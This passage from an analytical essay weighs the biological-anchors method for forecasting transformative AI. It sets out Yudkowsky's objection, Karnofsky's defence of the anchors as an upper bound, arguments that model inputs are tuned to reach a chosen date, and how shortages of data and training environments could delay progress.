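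Nor can we convert the curve into effective compute. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties, meaning the loss that would remain however good the model. Under DeepMind's scaling law, compute depends on the excess above that floor. If the floor is zero, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 3 times as much effective compute. With a floor of 0.5 it takes 19 times as much, and with a floor of 0.65 about 270 times. (The law describes other text, so these numbers only illustrate how sensitive the conversion is.)

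Both companies also plot loss against time, so a fall could come from bigger training runs, better algorithms or both. Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. A forecaster would also need that chart to separate the two causes.

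## Whether brains and evolution can tell us what a machine needs

Using better growth rates makes Cotra's date twenty years earlier but keeps her premise that the computation in brains, genomes and evolution is a useful guide to how much a machine needs. Yudkowsky rejects that premise in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters from Moravec in 1988 to Open Philanthropy in 2020. He tells each of them to discard their estimate because he doesn't think it can be repaired.

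### Yudkowsky's objection

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know so little about how either turns it into thought.

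Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk at the time, replied that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power and had reached roughly insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect. He thinks computation meets both conditions. The evidence for the first is strong, but it shows only that more compute helps, not how much is enough. The method needs the second condition to hold, and whether it does depends on a loose judgement about what counts as insect-like.

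Yudkowsky argues that even a perfect count of the brain's operations wouldn't tell us when advanced AI will arrive, because the compute a machine needs depends on how much its builders know. He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Someone who believed the law would expect trouble eventually, but couldn't predict when without knowing today's minimum.

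Cotra models growing knowledge as a steady gain in efficiency. Yudkowsky replies that the advances that matter don't take that form. In 1988 programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, so Moravec had no reason to include training compute. The winning entry in 2007 for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because nobody yet knew how to get better results by using all that compute on one large network. Yudkowsky calculates that if compute requirements halve every two to three years, researchers should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 using 2006 methods and about fifty times as much compute as that system. He finds that absurd, since networks of more than a few layers barely worked in 2006.

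He is right that one rate can't describe such changes. Cotra's separate allowance for breakthroughs doesn't account for them either, because it only moves probability from "none of these" to the six paths and never suddenly cuts the compute a path needs by a factor of a thousand. Still, her projection only needs the average gain to be about right, and most of the gains since 2020 have come from improving the same general kind of network.

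The historical part of the argument is weaker. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations per second, his figure for the brain, by about 2010. They reached that speed in 2008, and AGI didn't follow. But commenters who checked his 1988 book found a less definite forecast. He predicted that a computer of that speed would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and a passage in the book discusses human equivalence in forty years, which would be 2028, so on that reading his forecast hasn't failed yet.

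Yudkowsky also cites the writer Charles Platt's generalisation that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast roughly fits this pattern. Karnofsky thought a trend line through past forecasts would give more than thirty years, and a commenter who fitted one agreed. Even if the pattern holds, it would be odd to reject a calculation because it gives a popular answer, though the popularity of the answer is a reason to check the inputs carefully.

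Yudkowsky says that Cotra's estimate is irrelevant, but also that it is predictably too high, since knowledge accumulates and brains are far from efficient. These claims seem to conflict, because an estimate known to be too high is still useful as an upper bound. The imaginary opponents in his essay raise this objection, and he concedes that there is "some justice" to it. He replies that the biological estimate reveals very little about dates, and that he thinks Cotra's dates are too late because of his own, quite different view.

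### A bound instead of a forecast

Karnofsky accepts much of this. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he writes that developers probably won't build transformative AI by brute trial and error on very long tasks, or in one "master run". He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work. He uses the paths to estimate the date by which it would be surprising if nobody had found a way to build transformative AI.

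The reasoning is easiest to see if we write the requirement as the smallest of the amounts that different methods would take:

*R* = min(*C*₁, *C*₂, *C*₃, …)

Here *C*₁ is the compute needed by one method, *C*₂ by another, and so on. If a method works, *R* can't be larger than that method's *C*. An unforeseen method can lower *R* but can't raise it. So the two main parts of Yudkowsky's objection, that machines will use computation differently and that the successful method will come from a new idea, weaken Cotra's medians as predictions, but each median is still an upper bound if its own method would work.

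Yudkowsky anticipates this defence and doubts that the method would work. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. That now looks wrong, because OpenAI's models have kept getting better at predicting text well past GPT-4. This evidence is limited, though, since nobody has trained a network of 3e14 parameters and reinforcement learning also accounts for much of what recent models can do.

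The lifetime path gives no bound, since it assumes a machine that learns as efficiently as a child, and no known method does. The long-horizon path gives a bound of 1e38 FLOP if gradient descent can train such a large network and somebody can build environments for training examples that last months or years. The evolution path relies least on present methods, because natural selection did produce intelligence once. But its 1e41 FLOP leaves out the compute needed to simulate the environment and any allowance for luck, which Erdil estimates could raise it to 1e47.

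Karnofsky turned the bounds into probabilities, with a range outside which he would have trouble understanding somebody's view.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

He argues that developers will be "swimming in compute" by 2060. On Cotra's projections for prices and spending, they could afford a run of about 4e33 FLOP that year, which is more than a hundred times the medium path's median but slightly less than half of the long path's. For 2100, he writes that it will be affordable to do as many computations as all animals in history. Taken literally, this is wrong by a wide margin, because the projection allows only about 2e36 FLOP. The evolution path relies least on present methods, but its requirement falls to that level only because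 Cotra guesses that better algorithms will reduce it by five orders of magnitude.

The 2036 row has a different problem, which is that an upper bound on compute can support a minimum probability of AI by some date but not a maximum, because a method that needs less compute could turn up at any time. Karnofsky's limit of 50% came from his sense that too many uncertain things would have to go right. By December 2025 he had moved above 50% for 2031 or so, well outside the range he had once found understandable. He wrote this in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), a discussion that Yudkowsky started about whether long timelines had steered Open Philanthropy's funding.

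Whether such a wide bound is useful depends on the decision. Karnofsky wanted to know whether advanced AI deserved urgent attention, and in the same discussion he says that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was more than enough to decide that. He also says that between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time on what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He argues that good decisions don't always need good predictions, which is a fair defence of his use of the method. But somebody choosing between a two-year and a ten-year research project needs to know how likely the early dates are, and the bound doesn't provide that probability. Yudkowsky advises adopting plans that would still work with two years' warning or less.

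Commenters on Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky disagreed about how useful a very distant upper bound is. One argued that programmers often find a tenfold saving in an algorithm, but a saving of twenty orders of magnitude means a completely different algorithm, which we can learn nothing about from the slow one. Another answered that if we know only that a number lies between two limits, we should spread our probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between them. If we do this from 7e28 FLOP, the effective compute of a large 2026 run at 3× a year, up to 1e41 FLOP, each order of magnitude gets about 8%. If the bound is really 1e47, each gets 5.5%, so even a millionfold error in the bound lowers the probability of the next few orders of magnitude by only a third. This result depends on the even spread, which is a way of handling ignorance and has nothing to do with biology.

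### Inputs chosen to fit a date

In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, Open Philanthropy explains how quickly it expects better algorithms to halve the compute needed, and Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced a date thirty years away. He argues that a forecaster with enough adjustable inputs can reach any date that already seems reasonable.

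Cotra's model does little by itself to determine the date, because its median varies widely with the inputs. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, an admirer of the model. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought right and getting a median of about 2030. The same model gave 2036 with Hobbhahn's inputs, 2052 with Cotra's and about 2090 with the superforecasters'.

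Yudkowsky asked Kokotajlo why he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his intuitions and not the other way round, though it was hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that intuition still plays a central role in his forecasts.

When a reader raised the same suspicion about Cotra, Scott Alexander defended her, saying he had looked into it and found that she had little freedom in estimating algorithmic progress because only one suitable study existed. The reader answered that the changes in her 2022 update showed how much freedom she had elsewhere. That seems right, since changing the path weights alone can move the result a long way.

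The model helps people find out where they disagree. Kokotajlo used to begin conversations about timelines by asking whether the other person had read Cotra's report. If so, he moved directly to how much compute would have been enough in 2020, where he thought her distribution should be much lower, and how fast that amount was falling. Two people who forecast 2030 and 2050 have little to discuss until they compare their assumptions. If they find that one assumes much faster algorithmic progress, they can measure that progress, as researchers have since done.

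This defence works best for inputs that someone can measure, and the training compute requirement isn't one of them. It also doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who isn't disputing the value of any input. One of the model's defenders suggested accommodating him by dropping the six biological paths and entering one's own distribution for the requirement. The spreadsheet would still be usable, but the change concedes his main point, because biology would then only loosely influence the forecaster's choice of distribution.

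### The argument over Alexander's defence

Alexander's retrospective in Astral Codex Ten revived the dispute in February 2026. He found the method sound apart from two of its growth rates, and he takes its record as evidence against dismissing all forecasts with uncertain inputs. But he recommends letting such forecasts change one's views only slightly.

A LessWrong user rejected even this partial defence. The user argued that rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of about two, since five such errors typically combine to a factor of less than five. But one input with no connection to reality ruins the whole product, and averaging several paths doesn't help if the thinking behind them is unsound. The user's main example was the evolution path, in which most of the computation happens in nematodes. The user compared Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10%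 chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of help from aliens, and said a prime minister wouldn't be reassured to hear that the two cancel out.

The comparison is unfair because the evolution path is meant to count a very wasteful search, which would include many worms. But the reply is right that the fact that the outer paths cancel out is no evidence that the middle path is sound.

The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm has already arrived. The LessWrong reply says it has, citing models that reason at length before answering. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times more than the last, but progress still sped up. Alexander considers the change too small to count. A commenter on the reply agreed with him, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person and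 so can't replace growth in training. Neither side can be proved right, because nobody said beforehand how large a change would qualify.

The LessWrong critic judges forecasts by whether they came true, and thinks Yudkowsky did much better than Cotra by that standard. Alexander counts it in the method's favour if the trends hold and the corrected model gives the right date. His test is easier to pass because he chose the corrections with hindsight. Both also have to assume that AGI is coming soon, since it hasn't arrived. Yudkowsky's forecast is also hard to score. *Biological Anchors* cites his even-odds bet on 2030, but he didn't make it entirely seriously. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* thought Yudkowsky's remarks would be closer than Cotra's median if AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy by itself arrives before 2037, and put the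 chance of that at about 55%. Yudkowsky replied that one can do better by saying "I don't know" than by saying a lot of wrong things.

Another defender in that discussion, who considers biological anchors a flawed way to predict timelines but better than the alternatives, proposed evidence that would bear directly on the biology. The method assumes that the gap between natural and human-made designs is about the same size across fields, so that findings from other technologies can be applied to brains and neural networks. The main support for this assumption is an eight-page document. Researchers could decide in advance which quantities to compare, add many more technologies, and repeat the comparison for 1950 and 2000. They would also have to explain why brain size should be matched to network size, rather than a brain's lifetime of learning to a network's training.

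This is the most useful proposal in the exchange because the study's result could count against either side. If the gaps were similar across fields and decades, Yudkowsky's comparison with 20 watts would be much less convincing. If they varied by many orders of magnitude, Cotra's factor of ten between brain and network would have almost no support. The defender thinks the study would take a lot of work and that Open Philanthropy was right to build Davidson's model first.

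### If no amount of compute is enough

All of this assumes that compute is the only thing missing, which Karnofsky lists as one of the method's weaknesses. A developer also has to give the model an enormous number of attempts at the important tasks, and it may be extremely hard to find the data or build the environments for that. Some tasks may not be learnable by trial and error.

A commenter who works on language benchmarks argued that language models were lucky, because people had already written a huge amount of text and each prediction can be checked against the next word. Few other abilities, the commenter said, come with such material. Someone else replied that companies can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years to build environments and collect examples. The first commenter wasn't convinced,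 because the data companies had bought so far was of kinds that were easy to produce.

Text is also running short at the scale Cotra considers. Under the 2022 data rule, her brain-sized network would need nearly 400 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has let developers improve their models without that much text, but it is harder to apply to work whose results take months to appear.

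Cotra's model allows for these possibilities by assigning a 10% probability to "none of these". One defender of the model reads this as a 10% chance that no amount of compute would have been enough with the ideas of 2020. He or she attributes about half of that to missing data and environments, and the other half to some essential design that no search would find. Readers who think these problems are more likely can raise the 10%.

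Raising the 10% to 25% reduces the weight on each of the six paths by a sixth, so Cotra's 18% chance by 2036 becomes 15%. That works for an obstacle that would last all century, but a shortage of data is more likely to cause a delay. If the target system needs training environments that nobody can build before 2040, the chance by 2036 should be close to zero, while the chance by 2100 might hardly change. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chances for very early dates, such as 2025, because data and testing would take time even when the compute was affordable. To represent this delay, the model would need a second date for each path, the year its training data becomes available, and transformative AI could not arrive before the later of the two dates.
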